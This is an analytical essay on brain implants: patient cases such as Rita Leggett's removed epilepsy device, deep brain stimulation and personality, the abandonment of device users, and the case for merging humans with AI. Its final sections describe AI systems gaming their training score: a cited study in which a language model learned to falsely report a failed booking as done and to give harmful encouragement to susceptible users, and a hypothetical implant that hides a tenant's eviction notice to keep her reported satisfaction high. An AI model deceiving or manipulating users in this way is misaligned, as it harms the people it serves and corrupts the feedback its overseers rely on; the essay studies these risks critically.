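The best-known case is Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy that no drug had controlled. In November 2010, aged 49, she joined a trial run by NeuroVista, a Seattle company. Surgeons in Melbourne laid 16 electrodes across the surface of her brain and ran wires under her skin to a unit in her chest, which sent the signals to a device she carried with her. After recording about half a dozen of her seizures, researchers fitted an algorithm to her brain's warning signs. A red light then came on about 15 minutes before a likely seizure, so she had time to take a drug that prevented it.

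She had been having about three seizures a month. During the two-year trial she had none, according to the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*. She could drive, and she could cook and bathe without fear.

Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the trial's 15 participants for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017). One of them, Patient 6, is evidently Leggett. She told them that the device felt "like an alien at first", but that she grew into it until "it became me". She also said that "with this device I found myself". She later told Kenneally that she and the device "were calibrated together".

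In 2013 NeuroVista ran out of money, and a woman with one of its implants learned that it would have to come out. She tried to buy it, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage. She was the last participant to give hers up. Her seizures returned, she no longer trusted herself, and nobody offered her counselling. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, followed her over six years and describe lasting trauma from the removal. To their knowledge, hers was the first clinical case of its kind. She began to cry when Kenneally visited her in January 2020 and asked about the device.

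The implant gave her only one kind of warning, and she decided what to do about it. It did not stimulate her brain or act on her behalf. If a device this limited can become part of someone's sense of who she is, an implant does not need to stimulate the brain to have that effect.

The Day suggests a simpler explanation, though, that her life may have been changed by control over her illness rather than by the chip. Someone who lost access to a drug that had stopped their seizures would also grieve. Gilbert first spoke to Leggett in 2015, two years after the removal, so her loss may have affected how she remembered the good years. She did speak of a missing part of herself, which suggests more than a lost treatment, but nobody can find out how she would have felt about an equally effective pill.

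### Other people with the same device

Of the six people Gilbert and colleagues interviewed, only Leggett described anything like a fusion with the implant, and most of the others were less attached to theirs. Four of the six, including Leggett, felt more confident or more in control, though one of these four said the implant had not changed him as a person. Another participant ignored the warnings and carried on as before.

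The sixth participant hated the device. Her story matches that of Hannah Galvin, a dancer whose epilepsy began at 16 and who joined the trial at 22. Kenneally reports that Galvin felt as if someone else were inside her head. The warning light flashed constantly because she was having up to a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She had coped by treating epilepsy as something outside her life, but the device made that impossible, and she became depressed.

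The algorithm was right about Galvin's seizures, but she said that having this accurate information left her with no control. Developers tend to assume that more accurate information gives people more control.

Galvin's case also shows how unreliable self-report can be. When a journalist asked her during the trial how she felt about joining it, she said her life was fine. Years later she told Kenneally, "I was too young to tell the truth."

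Gilbert and colleagues suggest that doctors could decline to implant such devices in people who already struggle with how their illness fits their self-image, at least until more is known. This might have spared Galvin, but it would keep a potentially useful treatment from others because of one bad reaction.

### Whether the removal wronged her

The removal may have been less hostile than the word "forced" suggests. Kenneally writes that everyone involved sympathised with Leggett and let her keep the implant for as long as possible. Its battery was designed to last three years, and NeuroVista would no longer exist to help her if a wire broke or the site became infected.

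Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs*, argue that removing Leggett's implant still wronged her, whether or not it was part of her mind. On the traditional view, a mind is located in the brain, so she lost something that her planning and decisions depended on. On the "extended mind" view, a device can be part of a mind if it is closely enough involved in thinking, so she lost part of herself. Either way, they say, the removal harmed her mind without her free agreement. She could refuse the operation only by keeping an implant that nobody would maintain, which they count as coercion.

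On the traditional view, the argument applies to much more than implants. A hospital that stops paying for an effective drug also takes away something a patient's life depends on, and people disagree about whether that violates a right or is only a hard decision about money. Leggett's case differs either because the device had become part of her or because removing it required surgery.

Whether removing an implant violates mental integrity also depends on the definition. *The Right to Mental Integrity* (Cassinadri, 2025) quotes an influential 2017 definition, co-written by Ienca, under which someone must have accessed and manipulated a person's neural signals. Removing a device that only recorded those signals does not obviously qualify. Cassinadri proposes a right against influences that bypass a person's reasoning and harm the mind, by causing either suffering or the loss of an ability.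 Leggett experienced both. But she knew about the removal and argued against it, so it is hard to see how it bypassed her reasoning unless the device was part of how she reasoned. The metaphysical question therefore matters under this definition.

The Miami Herald reports that Ienca has compared removing such a device without consent to removing an organ, and would allow it only for medical necessity. An abandoned implant with wires running from the brain to the chest might well meet that test. If so, the main wrong was starting the trial without a plan for the participants if the company failed, rather than removing the implant.

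Leggett consented to the experiment before she had lived with the device, though NeuroVista could argue that she had agreed to an experiment and that experiments end. *Consent in flux* (2026) describes how a device that starts as a tool can, with enough direct control and feedback, come to feel like part of the user's body. Removing a tool is like replacing a broken keyboard, but Leggett could hardly have known in 2010 that she would come to see the implant as more than a tool.

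### Personality and deep brain stimulation

There is much more experience with deep brain stimulation (DBS), and most patients benefit from it. Some also feel more like themselves with the stimulation on, as De Haan and colleagues found when they interviewed 18 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder for *Becoming more oneself?* (2017).

Others felt estranged from themselves. In 2006 Schüpbach and colleagues published a study of 29 French patients with Parkinson's disease whose movement had improved. Kenneally reports that within two years the marriages or relationships of 65 per cent had broken down and 64 per cent wanted to leave their careers. One patient compared himself to RoboCop. With 29 patients, 65 per cent is at most 19 people. Parkinson's disease itself strains many marriages, and the study had no comparison group without stimulation.

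Gilbert suspects that some of these couples had built their relationship around the illness, with one partner as the carer, so the relationship no longer worked once the patient improved. If he is right, recovery caused the breakdown, and an equally effective drug would have done the same.

In a study of 17 people with DBS, he also found that those who felt most alienated by their illness before surgery tended to feel most estranged afterwards. Patients can also become overconfident. One woman felt 15 years younger, tried to lift a pool table and ruptured a disc in her back.

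Doctors can sometimes test directly whether the current is responsible. In 1999 Bejjani and colleagues described a woman with Parkinson's disease who began to cry during stimulation and said that she no longer wanted to live. The depression lifted less than 90 seconds after they switched the current off, and she was soon laughing and joking with the examiner. This is far better evidence than an interview two years later, because little else could have changed in 90 seconds. Although the stimulation had apparently produced her despair, she explained it as people usually explain their moods, by giving reasons such as being tired and feeling worthless.

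Stimulation from a neural implant did not relieve one woman's obsessive-compulsive disorder, but it made her noticeably happier, and she asked her doctors to continue it. Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, use her case to show how hard it is to define a benefit. It is also hard to say how much weight her request should carry, since she made it in a state that the device had helped to produce. Ignoring it would be a mistake, though, because people on antidepressants also make decisions in a mood that their treatment has altered, and nobody dismisses their decisions for that reason.

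### How strong the evidence for personality change is

Gilbert himself has questioned the evidence that DBS changes personality, identity or autonomy. He, Viaña and Ineichen searched more than 1,500 articles for such evidence. In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2021), they report that philosophers were writing more and more about these changes, but very few studies had observed them in patients. They still considered the changes patients describe a serious concern and called for better ways to measure them.

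Vooijs and colleagues reviewed 100 publications on removing implants, of which 83 reported removal because of medical complications and only six because of changes in thinking or behaviour. In one trial, temporary changes in behaviour, mostly confusion, followed 4.2 per cent of deep brain stimulation procedures. Judy Illes, who worked with Gilbert on the 2017 interviews, does not believe that such treatments change who a person is, according to The Day.

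These numbers don't show that deeper changes are rare. Vooijs and colleagues counted publications, not patients, and left out most reports on four people or fewer, where doctors usually describe unusual reactions. They also found that studies of psychological harm had almost never assessed patients thoroughly before surgery, so there was no baseline for comparison. Standard tests may also miss these changes. Those French patients scored no worse than before on intellect, anxiety or depression, even as many of their relationships were breaking down.

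Some people feel changed by an implant, for better or worse. But researchers haven't established that implants generally change personality, or that stimulation changes it more than recovery from a long illness would. To find out, they would have to assess patients and their families before surgery and for years afterwards, and compare the patients with people who improved on drugs.

### Who wrote Bradford Smith's replies

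Bradford Smith, the Neuralink participant who used Grok to help draft his replies, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that he had used AI for the drafting but was responsible for the content. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses, an AI tool offered Smith several answers, and he chose one suggesting a bouquet of carrots because he thought it was creative and funny.

It was a good joke, but Smith had chosen it rather than thought of it, and his critics worry about blurring that difference. People learn something about a person from the jokes he makes, so a friend may learn less about Smith from the carrot joke than the friend thinks.

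Smith's answer is a good one about responsibility. A politician is answerable for a speech someone else wrote, and people with full use of their hands send messages drafted by chatbots every day. Smith could also read the draft and reject it. But responsibility is different from authorship, because a person can take responsibility for a sentence they would never have written.

The comparison with a politician also slightly understates the problem, because a politician who dislikes a speech can easily write another. Smith takes much longer to write a reply himself than to accept a draft, so he has a strong reason to settle for one that is nearly right. If the model learns from the drafts he accepts, it may adopt a style he only settled for, and his friends may mistake that style for his own.

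Researchers could measure how much Grok changes what Smith says by sometimes having him write his reply before seeing any suggestions, then comparing it with the draft he would otherwise have accepted. Without such a comparison, there is no way to know. If the drafts mostly save him effort, the worry is exaggerated, but if they regularly change his opinions or tone, he has lost more than he may realise.

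Speech implants that send words straight to a loudspeaker pose a harder problem, because the user cannot reject the words before they are spoken. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (2024) mainly discusses words that a user never meant to say aloud, but a plausible sentence that the user did not choose may be harder to disown.

### Dependence and abandonment

In the clearest cases of dependence, people relied on their implants for their health, not for ordinary planning or remembering. Vooijs and colleagues report that after doctors removed DBS systems from people with Parkinson's disease, a few suffered a severe withdrawal syndrome that nearly killed them. A woman treated for depression felt that removing her implant would take away what was keeping her alive. Leggett came closest to relying on an implant for ordinary planning, since she planned her days around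 its warnings.

Losing an ability twice can be especially hard. In 2014 Ian Burkhart became the first paralysed person to move his arm by thought with an implant, according to Medical Xpress (2023). He closed his hand and called it "the magical moment". Surgeons removed the implant in 2021 after an infection, and he lost the movement again. Like Leggett, he lost an ability that existed only with the device, though nobody abandoned him in the way Leggett felt abandoned.

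Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants while people were still using them. The American company sold the Argus II, which used a camera mounted on glasses and electrodes on the retina to give blind people a crude form of vision. More than 350 people received the company's implants. It stopped making them in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. In *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022), Strickland and Harris describe users who had to worry that any fault might permanently end their artificial sight. One man whose doctors wanted to give him an MRI scan could not find out from the company whether it was safe with his implant.

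This is stronger evidence than a single interview because hundreds of people were affected, and whether a company has stopped making repairs doesn't depend on a patient's memory or mood. The Argus II was an approved product, so the risk remains after a device leaves the trial stage. But the vision it gave was limited, and some users had already stopped using it, so many probably lost less than Leggett did.

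A merger would make abandonment worse, because a general-purpose AI also needs servers, updates and someone to pay for them. The company could switch off the model while the electrodes still worked perfectly. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (2025) raises the question of whether manufacturers should keep their property rights in devices that have become part of a person. Patients would need practical help as well as ownership, since Leggett would still have needed someone to replace the battery even if she had owned her implant outright.

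### Steering by an AI

Identifiable people have become dependent on their implants, been left without support for them, or been unsure whether their actions were their own. No published case describes an AI secretly steering an implant user towards its own aims or those of the company running it. The devices described here could hardly have done so, because NeuroVista's implant gave warnings and ordinary DBS delivers current at settings that a doctor chooses.

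*Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink et al., 2024) describes the nearest existing device, an experimental implant for depression. It reads activity in brain regions linked to one woman's symptoms and stimulates them when the activity crosses a threshold, so it changes her mood without a command. In *A custom brain implant lifted a woman’s severe depression* (Science News), she said it had changed her lens on life. But she shared her doctors' aim, and a device that relieves depression at a patient's request isn't manipulating her.

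*Staying in the Loop* raises the concern that self-adjusting stimulation could still take a person "out of the loop" in psychiatry, where it acts on states that people normally feel they control. If a patient becomes more sociable or loses interest in a hobby, she may find it hard to tell whether the device caused the change or she changed on her own.

The absence of reports of steering is only weak reassurance, because a person who is steered well wouldn't notice it. The woman in the 1999 case had reasons for despair that an electrode caused, and she might never have suspected the current if nobody had switched it off. Users may also be more concerned about other devices. Cassinadri mentions one DBS patient who worried less about the privacy of their implant than about that of their smartphone.

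Interviews will probably never settle whether an AI is steering someone. Researchers would also need the device's records of what it suggested and when it stimulated the brain. With the user's consent, they could withhold some suggestions or stimulation at random and check whether the user's choices changed. A change would show which decisions depended on the AI, but it would not prove manipulation, since good advice changes choices too. The user could then say whether they still stood by those decisions.

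## Would merging protect people from advanced AI?

People have accepted brain implants because of paralysis, epilepsy, Parkinson's disease or depression. The founders of Neuralink and Merge Labs, which Tom's Hardware ranks as the two best-funded American BCI companies, have also argued that people should merge with AI because they will otherwise lose out to it.

### What supporters have said

Elon Musk's argument for merging starts with a prediction that computers would soon surpass people "in every single way". He made it in 2019, in remarks that Daily Maverick published, and pointed to chess and Go, where computers had beaten the best players.

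According to Fortune (2024), Musk said that Neuralink's long-term goal was to improve the symbiosis between people and AI by letting people communicate much more information. He said that an AI working at terabits a second would otherwise get "bored" waiting for people who manage a few bits, and find it "like talking to a tree". Muskwiki, a fan-made collection of his statements, describes closing that gap in speed as partly "a hedge against AI".

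If an AI makes thousands of decisions between one human instruction and the next, nobody is really in charge of those decisions. A faster link might let people step in more often. This is a better argument than the worry that an AI would get bored, since a program can wait for input indefinitely.

Sam Altman made a broader case for merging in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He expected superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces all to arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people and AI should form "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, humanity might be only the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He therefore called merging "probably our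 best-case scenario".

This argument depends on AIs caring about people, which merging doesn't produce by itself. If AIs did care, people would be safe with them even without electrodes. Altman also said that a merge could mean everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", which would leave humans and AI as separate as before.

His examples of the merge so far are also discouraging. He wrote that phones "control us", that social media feeds determine how people feel, and that he had become addicted to the internet himself. In each case, people are closely tied to software that serves a company's aims, and this has not given them control over it.

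Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, came out of secrecy in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game developer Gabe Newell and others. TechInformed reports a valuation of roughly $850 million, while Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports $9 billion for Neuralink. Merge Labs wants to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and to send and receive information by ultrasound. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that the founders believe they can reach many more neurons than existing devices do. The mission on the company's hiring page is to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience", and it does not mention conflict between species.

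Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, sees merging more as a way to keep up with change than as a defence against AI. In an interview with Qualcomm (2012), he said that by 2045 change would be too fast for people to follow unless they enhanced their own intelligence with AI. Mind Matters' *Tech pioneer Ray Kurzweil* reports that he still expected a merger by 2045 when he spoke in 2019. The usual evidence for such forecasts is the falling price of computing. An article on merging mind and machine in Scientific American plots 49 calculating machines from across the 20th century and finds that the computing speed $1,000 could buy doubled every three years at first and every year by the end. This is good evidence about progress in computers, but not about progress in electrodes or surgery.

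The closest Chinese equivalent comes from Ming Dong, who runs the Tianjin laboratory behind the stroke study. Hannas and Chang, in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, attribute to him the prediction that human and computer will blend "without barriers". He presented this as an alternative to replacing people with AI.

### The argument step by step

These proposals differ in tone and method, but as a case for protection they all need the same three claims:

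1. AI will surpass people in the abilities that bring power.
2. People who are joined to it will share that power.
3. Sharing that power will keep human aims in charge.

Most critics of merging accept that AI will surpass people, because otherwise there would be little to protect anyone from. In 2019 Musk cited chess and Go as evidence, which was weak because those games have fixed rules and a clear winner, but AI has since moved far beyond games. It is harder to say when AI will surpass people. If it happens soon, people will need protection urgently but have hardly any time to build it. If it takes many decades, there may be time to develop a link between people and AI, but also to find safer kinds of protection.

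### Whether a link could arrive in time

If Altman and his company Merge Labs are both right, superintelligence will arrive long before the device that is supposed to join people to it. In a 2025 essay quoted in Zvi's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. According to Observer, Merge Labs says it thinks about its work "in decades rather than years".

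Neuralink is further along, but its trials are still tiny. According to the investment firm Social Capital, the company aims to do 10,000 implants a year by 2030, at $40,000 to $50,000 per patient. At that rate it would take a century to reach a million people, or about one in 8,000 of those alive today. Musk's forecasts have also been optimistic. In August 2024 he was fairly confident that within a year or two someone with an implant would outperform a professional video game player, but the company's figures for 2026 show several users performing about as well as an ordinary person using a mouse.

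AI might speed up the development of brain interfaces. OpenAI says it will help Merge Labs with research in bioengineering, neuroscience and device design. Devices that don't require surgery could also spread much faster than implants. Constantin (2026) reports in *The pieces are finally in place* that another start-up, Bridge Neurotech, has raised $13.5 million to read the brain by ultrasound without surgery.

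But some delays would remain even with better design. If a device causes harm that appears only after five years in the brain, researchers need five years to see it, even if a very clever AI designed the device. And an AI that could solve the remaining problems of neuroscience in a year or two would presumably already be the kind of AI people wanted protection from.

Timing is therefore a strong objection to merging as a defence for the whole population. It is a weaker objection to connecting only the few thousand people who oversee the most powerful AI systems, for whom 10,000 implants a year would be plenty. Everyone else would then have to trust those few thousand people, who might not deserve that trust.

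### A slow partner in a fast system

Even if the link arrives in time and works well, the human half will still think at human speed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the retina already sends nearly 10 million bits a second to the brain. The limit is how fast the brain can make sense of what it receives. Speeding that up would mean upgrading almost all of the brain, and a replacement for a whole brain would be an AI. He also thought people could get most of the benefits from devices outside the body, which are safer and easier to upgrade.

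A rule from computer design called Amdahl's law shows what a slow part does to a fast system. If a person must do a share *h* of a job and the AI does the rest *s* times faster than a person would, the whole job gets faster by a factor of:

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If a person does 10 per cent of the work and an AI that is 1,000 times faster does the rest, the pair is only about 10 times faster than the person alone. If the person's share falls to 1 per cent, the pair is about 91 times faster. A rival AI working without a person would be 1,000 times faster.

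Musk is right that bandwidth matters, but a faster link helps less when more of the delay comes from the person's thinking. If the person spends all of their 10 per cent communicating, and the link makes that ten times faster, the pair becomes about 92 times faster than the person alone. If they spend half of it communicating and half thinking, the pair becomes only about 18 times faster.

Supervision gets harder still when many AI agents work in parallel. Suppose 1,000 agents each send 60 messages in a day. Reading all 60,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take one person 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. A human supervisor would have to rely on summaries, probably written by another AI. An implant might deliver the summaries faster, but it could not show whether they had left out something important.

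People who compete on speed would therefore be tempted to bypass the human part, first for small decisions and then for larger ones. Kurzweil told Qualcomm that the non-biological portion of the merged intelligence would be "a billion times greater than the biological", in which case the person would contribute almost none of the system's intelligence.

A small human part could still direct an enormous artificial one, as a captain directs a ship, provided that the artificial part obeyed it. Licklider, for example, wanted people to set the goals while machines did most of the work.

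### Joined to a system with other aims

Whether an advanced AI would obey people is the problem of alignment, and merging does not obviously help with that. If an AI is well aligned, people can benefit from it through a screen, and an implant adds convenience more than safety. If it is badly misaligned, joining a person to it gives it access to that person's body, passwords, legal standing and perhaps moods. It could use the link to steer the person, and even if it did not, it would have a human accomplice who can sign contracts and enter buildings. Merging therefore protects people only if an AI is partly aligned and the link somehow improves its alignment.

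In a reply to Altman, Hudson (2017) made the related point that the argument "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". If a machine did want to, it would already be friendly. Otherwise, it would have little reason to keep a slow human part once it could do without one.

Discussing Musk's proposal in *Human Compatible* (2019), the AI researcher Stuart Russell suggests that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake earlier. He would rather build machines that learn what people want from their behavior and, because they remain uncertain about it, let people correct them. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for very capable systems, but the approach deals directly with the machines' aims.

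The link would also need to be trustworthy. Brains do not store ideas in a standard format, so something has to translate between a brain and an AI. In their 2020 report, Hannas and colleagues expected this common language to emerge "in the hidden layers of an AI program", the inner parts of a neural network, which engineers cannot read directly. A person would then depend on one AI to learn what another AI intended, with no independent way to check the translation.

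Some supporters hope that the human half would supply good values. Bostrom considered a version of this idea called augmentation, in which engineers would start with a person whose values are acceptable and make that person more intelligent, instead of writing values into a machine from scratch. He thought augmentation would look more attractive if other approaches seemed hopeless, but he warned that the process might corrupt the person's values and that human values are already imperfect.

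Merging could keep human aims in charge and still fail to protect people, a risk that deserves more attention than supporters usually give it. Human aims are the aims of particular people, who disagree and sometimes want to harm one another. If a fraudster merged with a perfectly obedient AI, a human would still be in charge, but the fraudster's victims would be worse off than before. Most people have never had enormous power and so haven't found out what they would do with it, and the record of those who have had it is mixed.

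### What a partial link might add

Supporters have better arguments for a more modest kind of link. It could, for example, improve oversight. When people see something go wrong, their brains produce a recognisable electrical signal within a fraction of a second. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues used this signal to make a robot change its choice while it sorted objects into two bins. A supervisor watching many systems at once might stop one of them faster this way than by reaching for a button.

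But the signal appears only if the person notices the mistake. People can easily see an object going into the wrong bin, but they may all miss a flaw in a long plan or a piece of software. The method would help with fast, visible errors, which are not the kind people fear most from advanced AI.

A brain link might also help an AI learn what people value. This would fit Russell's approach, since brain signals could add to what behaviour shows. But people can want something without endorsing the want. A smoker's brain may show a strong craving for a cigarette while the smoker is trying to give up. An AI that learned from cravings would get better at satisfying them. Altman made a similar complaint in *The Merge*, where he called attention hacking "the sugar epidemic of this generation". A brain link would give products designed to hold people's attention a more direct measure of what works.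 To learn what people value, the AI would also have to ask them what they think on reflection, and they could answer with a keyboard instead of a brain link.

Brain data could help alignment research in other ways. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault and colleagues include training AI models on recordings of brain activity among several possible routes to safer systems. The idea is worth testing, but it is an argument for neuroscience rather than for merging, because volunteers could provide the recordings in a laboratory without living with a permanent link.

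The remaining reply is that refusing to merge is also dangerous. Dean Ball argues in *Humanity's Next Leap* (Hyperdimensional) that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. He expects people to accept the risks of AI for now, but finds it hard to see how they will keep their collective grasp on the world without other breakthroughs, including an accelerated "fusion of man and machine".

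Ball is right that doing nothing also has risks, and that limits on AI could be oppressive. His argument shows that people need some response, but not that fusion would work. Fusion could also bring the surveillance he fears, since a government could learn more from a device that reads brains than from any inspection of data centres. Altman ended his essay by calling for worldwide coordination. If governments could coordinate well enough to merge everyone safely, they could probably also agree to slow AI down until they understood it better.

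### Brain-like AI as a safer kind

Some Chinese researchers hope to make AI safer by building it to work more like a brain, rather than by connecting people to it. Hannas and colleagues describe one aim of the Chinese programme as "a more human-friendly AI". The hope is reasonable up to a point, because a system that learned and formed concepts roughly as people do might misunderstand them less often.

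Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, quoted by Hannas and Chang, made a more specific argument in 2019. He wrote that narrow AI carries some risk because it will meet situations its designers did not expect, and that some general ability might make it more robust and adaptable. That is plausible for accidents such as a self-driving car failing to recognise an overturned lorry. But being robust is different from being aligned, and an AI with bad aims will be harder to stop if it copes well with surprises.

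Having nearly identical brains also doesn't stop people from deceiving and killing each other. Copying the brain's circuits would not automatically copy affection or conscience, and it might copy a desire for status. Bostrom thought that AI modeled partly on the brain might be especially unsafe, because engineers could get it to work without understanding why it worked.

Not all supporters of brain-like AI want people to stay in charge. Huang Tiejun, who expects machines to far outperform the brain they imitate, said at a 2019 conference that people should "absolutely" build superintelligence. He argued that humans evolve too slowly to compare with it and that the human race is "only at one stage". He added that superintelligence could help with problems people cannot solve, but his position is closer to welcoming a successor than to protecting people from one.

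### When refusing gets expensive

Merging might keep individuals from falling behind their neighbours even if it doesn't protect humanity as a whole, and people could adopt the technology for that reason whether or not it makes anyone feel safer. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and investors expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

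Suppose two lawyers compete for the same clients. A link costs each of them 2 points in money, health risk and dependence on the supplier. If only one lawyer has a link, he takes 5 points' worth of business from the other. The results for the two lawyers, A and B, are:

| | B refuses | B merges |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: 3 |
| **A merges** | A: 3, B: −5 | A: −2, B: −2 |

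Each lawyer does better by merging, whatever the other does. If both merge, neither gains any business and both are 2 points worse off than if they had refused. Nobody forced them to merge, but neither wanted this outcome. If the link also made them better lawyers, giving each an extra 3 points of useful work, both would be better off merged, and the technology would be more like a good computer.

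Making links cheaper would worsen the lawyers' problem, because the more people had them, the more anyone who refused would lose. People often treat the problem as one of access, in which the rich get implants and the poor don't. A lower price is the right solution for an expensive cancer drug, but even a generous subsidy would not help someone who doesn't want a company's software involved in her thinking. She would need protection for her choice to stay unlinked, such as a rule that her employer may not ask.

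All of this assumes that merged people would outcompete everyone else, and there is no evidence yet that they would. People often add little to a strong AI, and sometimes make its results worse, so an employer might prefer to use the AI alone. Competition would then push people out of the work instead of into a merger. Lawyers with implants, for example, would still lose their jobs if clients used the AI directly.

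### Racing between states

Governments could be in the same position as the lawyers. China's 2017 plan set out to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI. Hannas and Chang say this reminds them of a scenario from the AI safety literature, in which a country uses an early lead to get so far ahead that others can no longer compete. That is their interpretation of a common phrase in industrial policy, and the plan applies the phrase to AI in general, not to merging.

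But a misreading can start a race. An American official who reads that China plans to "merge" human and machine intelligence has a reason to fund an American merger, even though the Chinese word usually means "hybrid". A Chinese official who reads Musk and Altman has a similar reason to fund a Chinese one. Each side would then see the other's programme as evidence for its fears.

FAI's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) observes that people tend to describe the push beyond human limits as both a contest and fate, and uses Altman's essay as an example. The two ideas are a bad combination because if merging cannot be stopped, the only thing left to decide is who gets there first, and caution looks like losing. Altman wrote that the process "probably cannot be stopped", but the slow growth of implant trials suggests that regulators and surgeons can greatly slow at least the use of implants.

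Racing would be particularly dangerous with implants. A company can withdraw faulty software overnight, but removing a faulty implant would require surgery on every person who had one. Soldiers might also be among the first healthy people to receive implants, and they would find it hard to refuse a commanding officer. Hannas and Chang recommend bringing China into a strong international system of safeguards, which would make it easier for both sides to wait.

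### Power over the users

Whoever runs the AI side of a link decides how the system interprets every user's intentions, what it suggests, what it records and when it changes. This power differs from the advantage of having better access, because even a rich person with the best implant is still a user.

This power could end up with very few companies. OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs and is collaborating on its research. Altman runs OpenAI and sits on Merge Labs' board. If OpenAI also supplied the AI that interprets users' brain signals, the same small group would influence that AI, the advanced AI that merging is meant to protect against, and the device that connects people to it. Musk is already in a similar position, because he founded both Neuralink and the company behind Grok.

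The operator could influence many decisions without completely controlling anyone. If 100 million people each made ten decisions a day with the help of the same system, changing one in a hundred to favour its owner's products or politics would alter ten million decisions a day. Few users would notice. Social media companies already have some of this influence, but their users can look away from the screen.

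Equal access would not fix this, because if everyone on earth had the same free link, its operator would have as much power as possible. Users would be safer if they could choose which model ran on their device, inspect what it recorded, and turn it off without losing the ability to do their work. Competition might give them some of that choice, but the fastest model might come from the company they trusted least, and they might use it anyway because their colleagues did.

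## What can go wrong when an AI acts inside a feedback loop with the brain

The company behind a brain link could influence its users deliberately, but an AI could also learn to influence them without anyone intending it. This can happen when engineers train the AI to raise a score and changing the user raises it more easily than helping the user does.

### The loop step by step

Suppose the supplier of Ruth's hypothetical implant wants it to keep her content. The system repeats four steps:

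1. The AI reads her brain signals and estimates her state, for example that she is tense.
2. It acts. It might stimulate her brain, play music or hide an email from her landlord.
3. It reads her signals again, and perhaps asks how satisfied she is.
4. It turns the result into a score and becomes slightly more likely to repeat whatever raised it.

After thousands of rounds, the AI is very good at raising Ruth's score. It can do this without knowing why something works or wanting to deceive her. If hiding the landlord's email raises the score more than helping her answer it, the AI will hide more emails, and Ruth may feel fine until she is evicted.

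Researchers have already trained an AI on a score that came partly from people's brains. In *Towards personalized human AI interaction*, Shih, Jangraw and colleagues (2017) used a BCI to detect how interested passengers were in things they passed on a simulated drive. The AI driving the car learned to keep a safe distance from the car in front and to slow down near things that interested the passengers. It adapted the drive to them, as such a system should, but Ruth's system could also change the person whose brain it reads.

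### How this differs from a persuasive chatbot

Chatbots can learn to manipulate people from the same kind of training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model to earn approval from simulated users. In one test, its attempt to book a ticket failed, but the simulated user couldn't see the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, only 2 per cent of the users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and give them that encouragement, while behaving well with the rest.

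The experiment shows that a model can learn to manipulate users without being told to. The users were programs that the researchers had designed to reward bad behaviour, so we can't infer how often this would happen with real people.

A brain link can act earlier than a chatbot, which has to wait for a person to type something, usually after a little thought. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) describe a future robotic arm that detects the brain preparing to reach before the user is aware of wanting to. If the arm moved then, it would act on an impulse the user might have rejected a moment later.

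People read or hear a chatbot's words, so they can disagree with them or show them to a friend. They can't do this with electrical stimulation of the brain, because it contains no claim to dispute and nothing to show.

People resist manipulation partly by noticing that something feels wrong. Noticing this depends on mood, attention and memory, which brain stimulation may alter. If an implant made someone more trusting, that person would also be more inclined to trust the implant.

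A closed loop could weaken judgement, as alcohol and flattery can. People mostly cope with those, but a loop may be harder to handle because, unlike a drink, it could adjust to one person's thinking from moment to moment for years.

### Ten units of effort

The wrong score can lead an AI to manipulate its user. Suppose a system's score is the satisfaction its user reports, and it has 10 units of effort to use. Raising her real welfare by one point takes 2 units, and her report also rises by one point because she notices the improvement. Raising only the report, for instance by lifting her mood just before she answers, takes 1 unit per point. The system can therefore add 5 points to its score by improving her welfare, or 10 by raising only her report.

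| Units spent on real welfare | Units spent only on the report | Gain in welfare | Gain in reported satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the system spends *x* units only on the report, reported satisfaction rises by 5 + *x*/2 and welfare by 5 − *x*/2. Each unit it moves from helping to faking raises reported satisfaction by half a point and lowers welfare by half a point, so reported satisfaction is highest when the system doesn't help at all. The company then sees twice the gain in satisfaction that honest help would have produced. A more capable system wouldn't fix this, because with 20 units it could raise reported satisfaction by 20 points and still not improve welfare.

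This result depends on invented figures for how much effort helping and faking take. If helping took less effort than faking, the same system would help. Helping may often be easier at first, since relieving someone's pain is a good way to make them report less pain. The incentive to fake grows once the system has solved the easy problems and can raise the score further only by doing something difficult or by changing the report.

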